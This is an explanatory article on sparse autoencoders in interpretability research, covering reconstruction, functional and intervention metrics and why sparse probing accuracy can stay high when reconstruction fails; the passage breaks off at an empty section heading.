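# Sparse probing accuracy as a measure of feature utility, and why it can stay high when reconstruction fails

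## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to split the internal numbers (activations) of a larger one into parts a person can interpret. One score for judging an SAE is sparse probing accuracy. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from a handful of the SAE's units. If it predicts well, researchers usually infer that the SAE has found something meaningful. Other scores measure how closely the SAE can rebuild the original activations, or how the larger network behaves when it runs on the rebuilt version. Probing accuracy does not always rise and fall with these scores.

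### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. At every layer, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the activation $x$. Much SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used throughout this literature, $d$ is 2,304.

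The individual entries of $x$ need not mean anything on their own. In the residual stream nothing in the model's arithmetic singles them out: one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it to match, and have the same model. Researchers therefore look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents (that the text is in French, say), corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi_i$, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

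$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there is good evidence of representations that no single direction captures.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can write about many subjects presumably tracks more than 2,304 properties. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in the extra properties by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$, but features stored this way interfere with one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features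 in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the network arranged them as a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, the activation measured along a neighbour's direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. If both are present with strength 1, each measures 1.31. These errors do little harm if only a few features are ever active together, because the features seldom overlap and a nonlinear step can remove the small false readings. Sparsity may also allow an outside observer to recover the features, since a sparse vector can often be reconstructed from a compressed version of it.

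Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things for reasons other than superposition, although this behaviour is often cited as evidence for it.

### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to get from $x$ back to the short list of active features. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

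The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries at zero. The output $z$ is the code, and its entries are the latents. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. For *SAEBench*, a public suite of SAE evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and the largest of these numbers is about 28 times $d$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of the active latents' columns, each scaled by its latent's value. The decoder has the same form as the weighted sum above, with learned directions in place of the $\phi_i$.

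Papers often use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, but a latent is something the autoencoder learned, while a feature is something the model represents. The scores are supposed to help researchers decide whether the two match.

Nobody labels any features during training. The standard recipe minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. A penalty on the number of active latents would be closer to the aim, but that number does not change when a latent's value changes slightly, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. The sum has a loophole, though. Halve every latent and double every decoder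 column, and $\hat{x}$ stays the same while the penalty drops by half, with nothing any sparser than before. Training code therefore usually holds the columns to length one. Another side effect is harder to remove: because the penalty falls on magnitude, latents come out too small even where a feature is plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage.

Much of the later work on SAEs changes $\sigma$. The baseline, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero and relies on the penalty for further sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adapted TopK from an older design. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each token and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps an average of $k$ entries per token across a batch, which lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one. After training,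 a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and zeroes the rest.

The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changes the loss instead. It takes a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and requires the first $m_1$ latents to rebuild the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set. Leaving aside an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the separate errors,

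$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. The nesting is a response to a distortion called feature absorption. The token "short" always begins with S. An autoencoder with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" would need both on that token, and it can save one by folding the S direction into the decoder column for "short". The "starts with S" latent then stays at zero on "short", and anyone who took its label at face value would go wrong there. Early latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder have to do without the later, more specialised ones in their own reconstructions, so this saving is not open to them.

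### Reconstruction error and sparsity

Nearly every SAE paper reports a measure of sparsity and a measure of reconstruction. The sparsity measure is $L_0$, the average number of non-zero latents per token. For reconstruction there is the mean squared error, the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, but its size depends on how large the model's activations happen to be. Explained variance removes that dependence:

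$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A value of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. At 0 the autoencoder does no better than an output of $\bar{x}$ every time, and a bad enough autoencoder falls below zero. Gao and colleagues report the fraction by itself, as a normalised error, so 0.2 on their scale is an explained variance of 0.8.

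Reconstruction error falls as more latents are allowed to be active, so papers that propose new architectures usually plot error against the number of active latents and argue for a better trade-off. A good trade-off does not guarantee interpretable latents. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both give the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly using a single latent at a time, but only by acting as a lookup table.

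### Running the model on the reconstruction

Even a small squared error can affect something the model relies on. Functional metrics test for this by comparing the model's normal predictions on a text with those it makes when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ at the chosen layer and the later layers run on $\hat{x}$.

Loss recovered does this with cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It takes three measurements: $H_{\text{clean}}$ for the undisturbed model, $H_{\text{rec}}$ with the reconstruction in place, and $H_{\text{abl}}$ with the activation replaced by zeros (an operation called zero ablation). Then

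$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{abl}} - H_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{abl}} - H_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 nats (natural-log units), the loss under ablation is 11.0 and the loss under reconstruction is 3.4. The score is 7.6/8.0 = 0.95, even though the extra 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token has typically dropped by about a third. Even a disastrous reconstruction loss of 5.0 would score 0.75. Gao and colleagues object to the metric because zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to report how much pretraining compute a model with the same loss would have needed.

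Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole predicted distribution instead of the probability of one token. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $t$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree everywhere. Suppose the clean model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model running on $\hat{x}$ gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first candidate is the right one, cross-entropy has not changed at all. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is about 0.17 nats.

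Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a score with a maximum of 1, $1 - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{rec}} \| P_{\text{clean}}) / D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{abl}} \| P_{\text{clean}})$. They use it for networks with random, untrained weights. Loss recovered is meaningless for these networks because they predict about as badly with their activations as without them, so there is almost no loss to recover.

### Changing the latents

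Intervention metrics change or delete latents and measure what follows. Three from SAEBench come up repeatedly.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, such as biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. The evaluator zeroes the latents most strongly tied to gender and measures how accurately the classifier predicts profession on balanced data. The score is $(A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}})/(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}})$, the fraction of the possible improvement that was achieved, where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the latents are zeroed, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept.

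Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) carries the idea over to datasets with several classes. The evaluator trains one probe per class, deletes the latents most relevant to one class, and subtracts the average drop in accuracy of the other classes' probes from the average drop for the targeted class, so that the score is high when each class has latents to itself. (Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but their text treats a higher score as better.)

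RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others. The evaluator encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies a learned selection of latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and lets the model continue the text. Half of the score depends on whether the continuation now places Paris in Japan, and the other half on whether it still gives French as the language spoken there.

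For SCR and TPP the evaluator typically adds the reconstruction error back in after the edit. If $S$ is the set of deleted latents and $w_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$, the edited activation is

$$\Big(\hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i w_i\Big) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i w_i.$$

The correction retains whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so a poor reconstruction need not lower either score. Both scores use classifiers on stored activations, so computing them doesn't require running the model's later layers. RAVEL, by contrast, omits the correction and runs the model.

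### Why none of these scores is direct

The direct test of an SAE would compare its latents with the model's features one by one, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first announced *SAEBench*, they described the core difficulty: "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

Better training would not necessarily produce a list of the true features. Suppose activations arise as $x = D^* z^* + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D^*$ are the true feature directions, $z^*$ is a sparse vector of their strengths and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder. Training could at best recover $D^*$ and $z^*$ up to reordering and rescaling. Classical dictionary learning, the older theory behind SAEs, guarantees even this only when the true directions are close to perpendicular. When they overlap heavily, several sparse codes can produce the same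 activation, and a low reconstruction error does not show which one is correct. Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind but did not commit to it.

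One way around the problem is to use synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known features, with correlations and hierarchies among them, so that an evaluator can check an autoencoder against the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 known directions to test whether sparse probing and two other metrics that have been questioned, SCR and TPP, track an autoencoder's actual quality. How well results on this data carry over to a language model depends on how closely the synthetic features resemble the model's own.

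Real models come with no list of their true features to check an autoencoder against, so evaluators use the k-sparse probe as a partial substitute. They pick a concept that people can label and that the model presumably represents, then train a linear classifier to predict it from only $k$ latents (a different $k$ from the one in TopK). The classifier's accuracy depends on the latents $z$, explained variance depends on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and loss recovered depends on what the rest of the model does with $\hat{x}$. These scores can disagree. Probe accuracy can hold steady while the reconstruction and the model's behaviour deteriorate, and the reconstruction can recover while the accuracy of few-latent probes does not. Why does this happen, and what does high probe accuracy show about features when it does?

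## How a sparse probe is selected, trained and scored

### Probing single neurons

Researchers used sparse probes on neurons before they had autoencoders to evaluate. An ordinary probe can use every entry in a layer's activation, so a good score shows that the layer contains the information but gives little idea where. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) let the classifier use at most $k$ neurons and varied $k$. They defined a neuron as one entry of a layer's activation directly after a nonlinear function. That function acts on each entry separately, so the axes matter there in a way that they do not in the residual stream, and a single entry may mean something by itself.

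A small $k$ helps to locate the concept. A probe with three inputs is also much less able than one with thousands to pick up accidental correlations in the dataset, or to assemble a concept that the model itself doesn't represent.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because there are so many possible sets. A layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which allows about 134 million pairs and roughly $10^{29}$ sets of eight. No known method finds the best set quickly in general, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by the gap between their average values on positive and negative examples. The F-statistic compares that gap with the spread inside each class. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. A fourth method trains a probe on all the neurons with an $L_1$ penalty, which penalizes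 the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to zero, then ranks neurons by the size of their weights. The paper adds optimal sparse probing, in which a solver searches for a provably best set, and adaptive thresholding, which repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights and retrains. After using any of these methods, the researchers fitted a new logistic regression to the $k$ chosen neurons.

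They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of examples the probe flags that really are positive) and recall (the share of positives that it flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The averages below cover all models and concepts, with the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 at $k=1$ | F1 at $k=8$ | Seconds per run |
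|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of an $L_1$ probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest rule scores within two points of the best with a small fraction of the compute, which is why Karvonen and colleagues say they use it in SAEBench. The methods that weigh neurons jointly score slightly higher at $k=8$, presumably because they can avoid picking several neurons that carry the same signal. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, which is high for no selection. They may not be entirely random, however, since the paper describes a preliminary filter, applied in all its experiments, that kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means.

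### What the neuron study found

The study covered more than 100 concepts in seven models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word when it appears without the other. Many single neurons separated the classes almost perfectly on the probing dataset, but on a wider sample of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" from every other word combination the researchers had observed, with almost no errors. They interpreted this as superposition in a real language model.

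Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to serve one purpose, such as one for French text and another for code in the language Go. Evidence beyond the probe came from setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which raised its loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, the same operation raised the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but this varied by concept. The number hardly changed for parts of speech, and a broad concept can spread over more neurons if a larger model splits it up. For example, a smaller model may have one neuron for capital letters where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

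Gurnee and colleagues caution that a probe score can have more than one explanation, and most of their cautions carry over to autoencoders. If one neuron predicts "athlete" poorly and five neurons predict it well, the cause could be superposition, or it could be five neurons that each represent a different sport. A concept can also be an intersection of other concepts. A model with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" may not need a fourth for living female soccer players, and a probe for that group would do badly at $k=1$ and well at $k=3$.

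The choice of negative examples can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, which the dataset barely contained because they are so rare among randomly sampled tokens. Probing also gives limited insight into what causes a model's outputs. Single neurons predicted a person's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive, but deleting these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to such questions.

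### From labelled texts to a score

Sparse probing works much the same way on an autoencoder's latents as on neurons. The case for treating latents as the right units is stronger because their training favours sparsity.

The evaluator starts with texts $j = 1, \dots, n$ and labels $y_j$, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A dataset with several classes becomes several binary tasks, such as "French or not French". The evaluator puts some texts in a training set and holds out the rest for testing. It then runs the language model on each text up to the chosen layer and encodes the activations, which gives a value $z_{jti}$ for latent $i$ at token $t$ of text $j$.

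The label belongs to the whole text, while the latents have a value at every token, so the evaluator must reduce each latent to one number per text. Mean pooling averages over the $T_j$ tokens:

$$\bar z_{ji} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} z_{jti}.$$

The alternative is to keep only the last token, $\bar z_{ji} = z_{jT_ji}$. Mean pooling and last-token pooling can give very different values for the same latent. If a latent is 10 on five tokens out of a hundred and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.5, the same as that of a latent that is 0.5 on every token. Mean pooling therefore cannot separate a latent for French from one for French nouns, as Gurnee and colleagues pointed out for neurons. With last-token pooling, the value of the latent that fires on five tokens is most likely zero, and the probe's success depends on whether the model has carried the relevant information to the last token.

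Next comes the ranking. With $P$ the positive training texts and $N$ the negative ones, the score of latent $i$ is

$$s_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} \bar z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \bar z_{ji}\,\right|.$$

The evaluator keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ latents with the highest scores. The absolute value lets in latents that go quiet when the concept is present, so an "English" latent can help to detect French. (Gurnee and colleagues define the rule with the absolute value in their main text and without it in an appendix.)

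The classifier is a logistic regression on the chosen latents. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

$$p_j = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \bar z_{ji}\Big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\, y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j) \,\big] + \lambda R(w)$$

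over the $n$ training texts. The first part is cross-entropy, and $R$ is an optional penalty on large weights. The probe answers "yes" where $p_j$ exceeds one half, and its accuracy is the share of correct answers on the held-out texts.

The evaluator does not use the decoder to select, train or score the probe. It ranks the latents and fits the probe weights separately for each autoencoder, so comparing two autoencoders means comparing two refitted probes, which may rely on latents with nothing in common.

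### A worked example

Take eight training texts, four of them French, and an autoencoder with three latents. The entries are pooled values.

| Text | French? | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | yes | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | yes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | yes | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

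Latent 1 averages 3 on the French texts and 0.25 on the others, so $s_1 = 2.75$. For latent 2 the averages are 1 and 0, so $s_2 = 1$. For latent 3 they are 1 and 0.5, so $s_3 = 0.5$.

With $k=1$ the evaluator keeps latent 1. Logistic regression without a penalty gives $p = \sigma(1.28\,\bar z_1 - 1.55)$, which reaches one half at $\bar z_1 \approx 1.2$. Texts A, B and C are above this threshold, so the probe labels them French. Text H, with $\bar z_1 = 1$, gets a probability of 0.43. The only mistake is text D, which is French but does not activate latent 1, so the accuracy is 7/8. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/4. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this combination may mean that the unit represents something narrower than the concept. Perhaps latent 1 responds to everyday French and text D is a contract.

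With $k=2$, the evaluator adds latent 2, which fires only on D. The rule "French if $\bar z_1 + \bar z_2 > 2$" then classifies all eight texts correctly. Because the two classes separate perfectly, larger weights would always lower the cross-entropy, so the fit would have no finite solution without the penalty, which keeps the weights from growing indefinitely. A real evaluation would then count errors on new texts. A French poem on which both latents stay at zero would be misclassified at either $k$.

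Multiplying latent 3 by three and dividing its decoder column by three leaves a ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction unchanged, as with the loophole in the training penalty. But $s_3$ rises to 1.5, past latent 2's score, so the top two latents are now 1 and 3. Texts D, E and G all have zeros on both, so the probe can't tell D from the other two, and accuracy at $k=2$ drops back to 7/8. Fixing the length of the decoder columns prevents this rescaling, but latents still differ in the size of their values, and the difference of means grows with that size. The rescaling would not have changed the F-statistic or mutual information.

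A low score at a given $k$ can therefore mean that the ranking did not place the right latents in the top $k$. An evaluator who tried every pair would have found latents 1 and 2 in both versions.

### Three protocols

Gao and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by trying every latent. For each of 61 binary tasks they fit a separate logistic regression to each latent and record the lowest cross-entropy,

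$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ -y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)) \big]$$

(The paper omits the minus signs.) A lower score is better. On a balanced task, a latent that carries no information about the label scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and latent 1 in the example above would score 0.38. Rescaling a latent doesn't change its score, because $w$ can be rescaled to compensate.

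In this formula $z_i$ is the latent's value before TopK, so it is a linear function of the activation, and the score measures how well the best single encoder direction separates the classes. A latent could score well and still seldom appear in the sparse code that the decoder receives. The score improved during training even though the autoencoder never saw a label, and it was substantially better than the score from single channels of the residual stream. Autoencoders with more latents generally scored better too, which is partly to be expected because the score is a minimum over more candidates. Gao and colleagues consider the metric's major limitation to be its reliance on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

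SAEBench follows the procedure set out above more closely. Its sparse probing test has 35 binary tasks from five datasets: professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and the topics of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off at 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use mean pooling, which they found slightly more accurate than taking each latent's maximum, and rank latents by the difference of means. They report accuracy for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 and focus on $k=1$. Their main baseline, a probe on $k$ entries of the residual stream, scores 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They also compare against principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The autoencoders' advantage over these grows considerably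 between $k=1$ and $k=5$.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) introduced the test now known as sae-probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They wanted to know whether probes on latents could beat ordinary classifiers, which explains several differences in design. They assembled 113 binary datasets, some chosen to be hard, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They took only the last token, as most probing studies do, so that the preceding text would contain the information the probe needed. They ranked latents by the absolute difference of means and fitted a logistic regression with an $L_1$ penalty, choosing the best of ten penalty settings on validation data. Since this penalty can set weights to zero, a probe given 16 latents may use fewer.

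Larger values of $k$ gave better probes. The paper mainly reports results for $k=16$, where a person can still inspect the probes, and $k=128$, where they perform better. The baselines are five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* turns the study into a test for any autoencoder. It has a separate command for running the baselines, and its example evaluates an autoencoder at $k=1$ and $k=16$.

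Kantamneni and colleagues score probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the mix of classes, but its accuracy depends on that mix. A probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time if one text in five is positive. The metrics can differ even on the same predictions, as in the worked example, where the probe on latent 1 has an accuracy of 0.875, an F1 of 0.857 and an AUC of 0.844 (counting ties as half).

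| | Gao and colleagues | SAEBench | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 binary tasks | 35 binary tasks from 5 datasets | 113 binary datasets |
| Pooling | none given in the definition | mean over tokens | last token |
| Selection | every latent tried | difference of means | absolute difference of means |
| $k$ | 1 | 1, 2, 5 | 16 and 128 in the paper |
| Classifier | logistic regression | logistic regression | logistic regression with $L_1$ penalty, tuned on validation data |
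| Score | lowest cross-entropy | accuracy | AUC |
| Baseline | single residual-stream entries | $k$ residual-stream entries; principal components | five classifiers on raw activations |

These choices affect how much accuracy rises with $k$, as well as the level of the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports accuracies on both SAEBench's original test and sae-probes for one autoencoder with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma models. Accuracy rises from 0.722 at $k=1$ to 0.852 at $k=5$ on the original test, but only from 0.763 to 0.800 on sae-probes. The first increase suggests that this autoencoder usually spreads a concept over several latents, while the second suggests much less spreading. The tests differ in datasets, pooling and penalty, so the figures do not show which of these is responsible.

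### Where a concept is and whether it is there

Accuracy at $k=1$ is evidence about localisation, meaning whether a single latent tracks the concept. If it is high, a researcher can expect that latent to be on for most positive texts and off for most negative ones, at least among texts like those in the dataset. The concept may still be in the code even when this accuracy is low.

To find out whether it is, one can fit a full-latent probe, which may use every latent. Its accuracy is evidence about presence. A third classifier, fitted to the raw activations, shows how much was available before encoding. Writing $A_1$, $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{raw}}$ for the three accuracies,

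$$A_{\text{raw}} - A_1 = (A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{full}}) + (A_{\text{full}} - A_1).$$

The first bracket estimates what was lost in encoding, and the second estimates how far the concept is from being captured by one latent. If the accuracies are 0.94 for the raw activations, 0.92 for all latents and 0.70 for one latent, nearly all of the shortfall is in the second bracket. The autoencoder has kept the information but spread it across several latents. If the full-latent probe had also scored 0.70, the encoder would probably have caused the loss. If accuracy on the raw activations were poor, we could conclude little about the autoencoder, because the model may never have made the concept available to a linear classifier.

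Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which information was present among neurons but not localised in a few of them. On a dataset of true and false statements, probes with few neurons did quite poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the number of neurons, $k$, reached about 1,024, where it was 90% in the best layer. The researchers had hoped to find a dedicated "falsehood" neuron, but they concluded that the large probe was probably detecting a pattern of confusion that accompanies unexpected statements.

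The first bracket includes the difficulty of fitting the full-latent probe. With an autoencoder of 65,000 latents, that probe has 65,000 weights to estimate from perhaps 4,000 texts, so it can do worse than the raw probe on new texts even if the encoder discarded nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues chose not to train on all the latents because they hypothesized that a small number of them encode the concept. The second bracket includes failures of the ranking, as when latent 3 displaced latent 2 above, and it does not distinguish superposition from a concept that is a union of narrower ones.

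The first bracket measures the loss or gain for a linear classifier, so it can even be negative. Encoding cannot add information about the text, but it can make information easier for a linear classifier to use. Suppose a concept is present whenever the activation along some direction, $u$, is above 1 or below −1. A linear probe on $u$ has only one threshold, so it must get one side wrong. Two ReLU latents, $\max(0, u-1)$ and $\max(0, -u-1)$, solve the problem because their sum is positive exactly when the concept is present.

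Probes can also find task-relevant information in a model's activations fairly easily. Karvonen and colleagues probed the residual stream of Pythia-1B on the SAEBench tasks and reached 94% accuracy. They still reached 84% when the model was untrained, with randomly initialized weights.

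## Why a probe can succeed where reconstruction fails

A k-sparse probe only has to recover one yes-or-no label from a few latents, which is much easier than reconstructing the whole activation at every token closely enough for the rest of the model to run on it. Probing also involves less of the autoencoder, because it never uses the decoder.

### Shuffling the decoder

Take a trained autoencoder and write $v_i$ for the decoder column of latent $i$. Now shuffle the columns, so that latent $i$ gets the column that belonged to latent $\pi(i)$. The reconstruction becomes

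$$\hat{x}_{\text{shuf}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, v_{\pi(i)}.$$

The latent for French text might now add the direction for semicolons. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the shuffled sum usually has about the right length but points in an almost unrelated direction. If the reconstruction was good before the shuffle and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is close to the mean activation, the squared error rises to roughly twice the total variance. This happens because the output lacks the activation's true deviation from the mean and contains a wrong one of similar size. Explained variance falls to about −1, which is worse than always outputting the mean.

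Changing only the decoder does not change the probe's accuracy at all, because every step of the scoring uses only $z$, which does not depend on the decoder. This holds for any autoencoder, dataset and $k$.

A milder version of the shuffle can happen by accident. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, fine-tuned publicly released autoencoders with a procedure that resets every decoder column to length one after each step. The decoder columns of the ReLU autoencoders that SAEBench provides for Pythia-160M have lengths between 0.45 and 0.74. When the researchers did not first move these lengths into the encoder, a single training step raised one autoencoder's reconstruction error from 0.058 to 0.168. The first step of a gradual warm-up barely changes the encoder, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the decoder. A probe on the latents would therefore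 have scored almost the same before and after the step.

The decoder matters during training, because the encoder learns from errors that pass back through it, but changes to the decoder after training don't affect the probe. Several other SAEBench scores would change after the shuffle. SCR and TPP subtract decoder columns from the activation, so they would remove the wrong directions, even though they add the reconstruction error back in. The absorption score would also change, because it measures how far each latent's decoder column points along the concept's direction.

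The probe that Gao and colleagues use depends on even less of the autoencoder. It takes each latent's value before TopK, so changing the number of active latents after training would change the reconstruction but not the probe score.

### Variance and class separation

An evaluator could make a probe depend on the decoder by fitting a classifier to the original activations $x$ and applying it to the reconstructions $\hat{x}$. Even then, accuracy and explained variance could differ widely, because squared error weights all variance equally, while a classifier needs only the part that separates the classes.

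Suppose that activations have the form

$$x = 2y\,u + \text{noise},$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if not, with equal probability, and $u$ is a direction of length one. The noise is Gaussian and independent of $y$. Its variance is 1 along $u$ and 495 in all the other directions together. The variance along $u$ is then $2^2 + 1 = 5$, out of a total of 500.

An autoencoder that keeps only the component along $u$ explains $5/500 = 1\%$ of the variance. A probe on that component predicts that the concept is present when the component is above zero. If the concept is present, the component is 2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the probe is wrong only if the noise falls below −2. Its accuracy is $\Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier using the full activation could do better, because the other directions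 contain no information about $y$.

An autoencoder that keeps everything except the component along $u$ explains 99% of the variance, but a probe on its latents gets 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

If the noise in the other directions were ten times larger, keeping only $u$ would explain 0.1% of the variance, and accuracy would still be 97.7%. In general, with a signal of $\pm a$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ along $u$, accuracy is $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, a formula that does not include the total variance.

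Whether training would produce the second autoencoder depends on how the remaining variance of 495 is distributed. If it were spread evenly over the 2,303 other dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, each would have a variance of about 0.2. The component along $u$, with a variance of 5, would then be the largest, and capturing it would reduce squared error more than capturing any other direction. If the 495 lay in three directions with 165 each, capturing any one of them would reduce squared error 33 times as much as capturing $u$. An autoencoder is most likely to lose a concept when a few unrelated directions hold most of the variance.

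One way to test this explanation is to whiten the activations before training, which rescales them so that every principal component has the same variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders but made reconstruction worse. We would expect this result if ordinary training neglects some low-variance directions that separate the classes.

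### When one direction dominates

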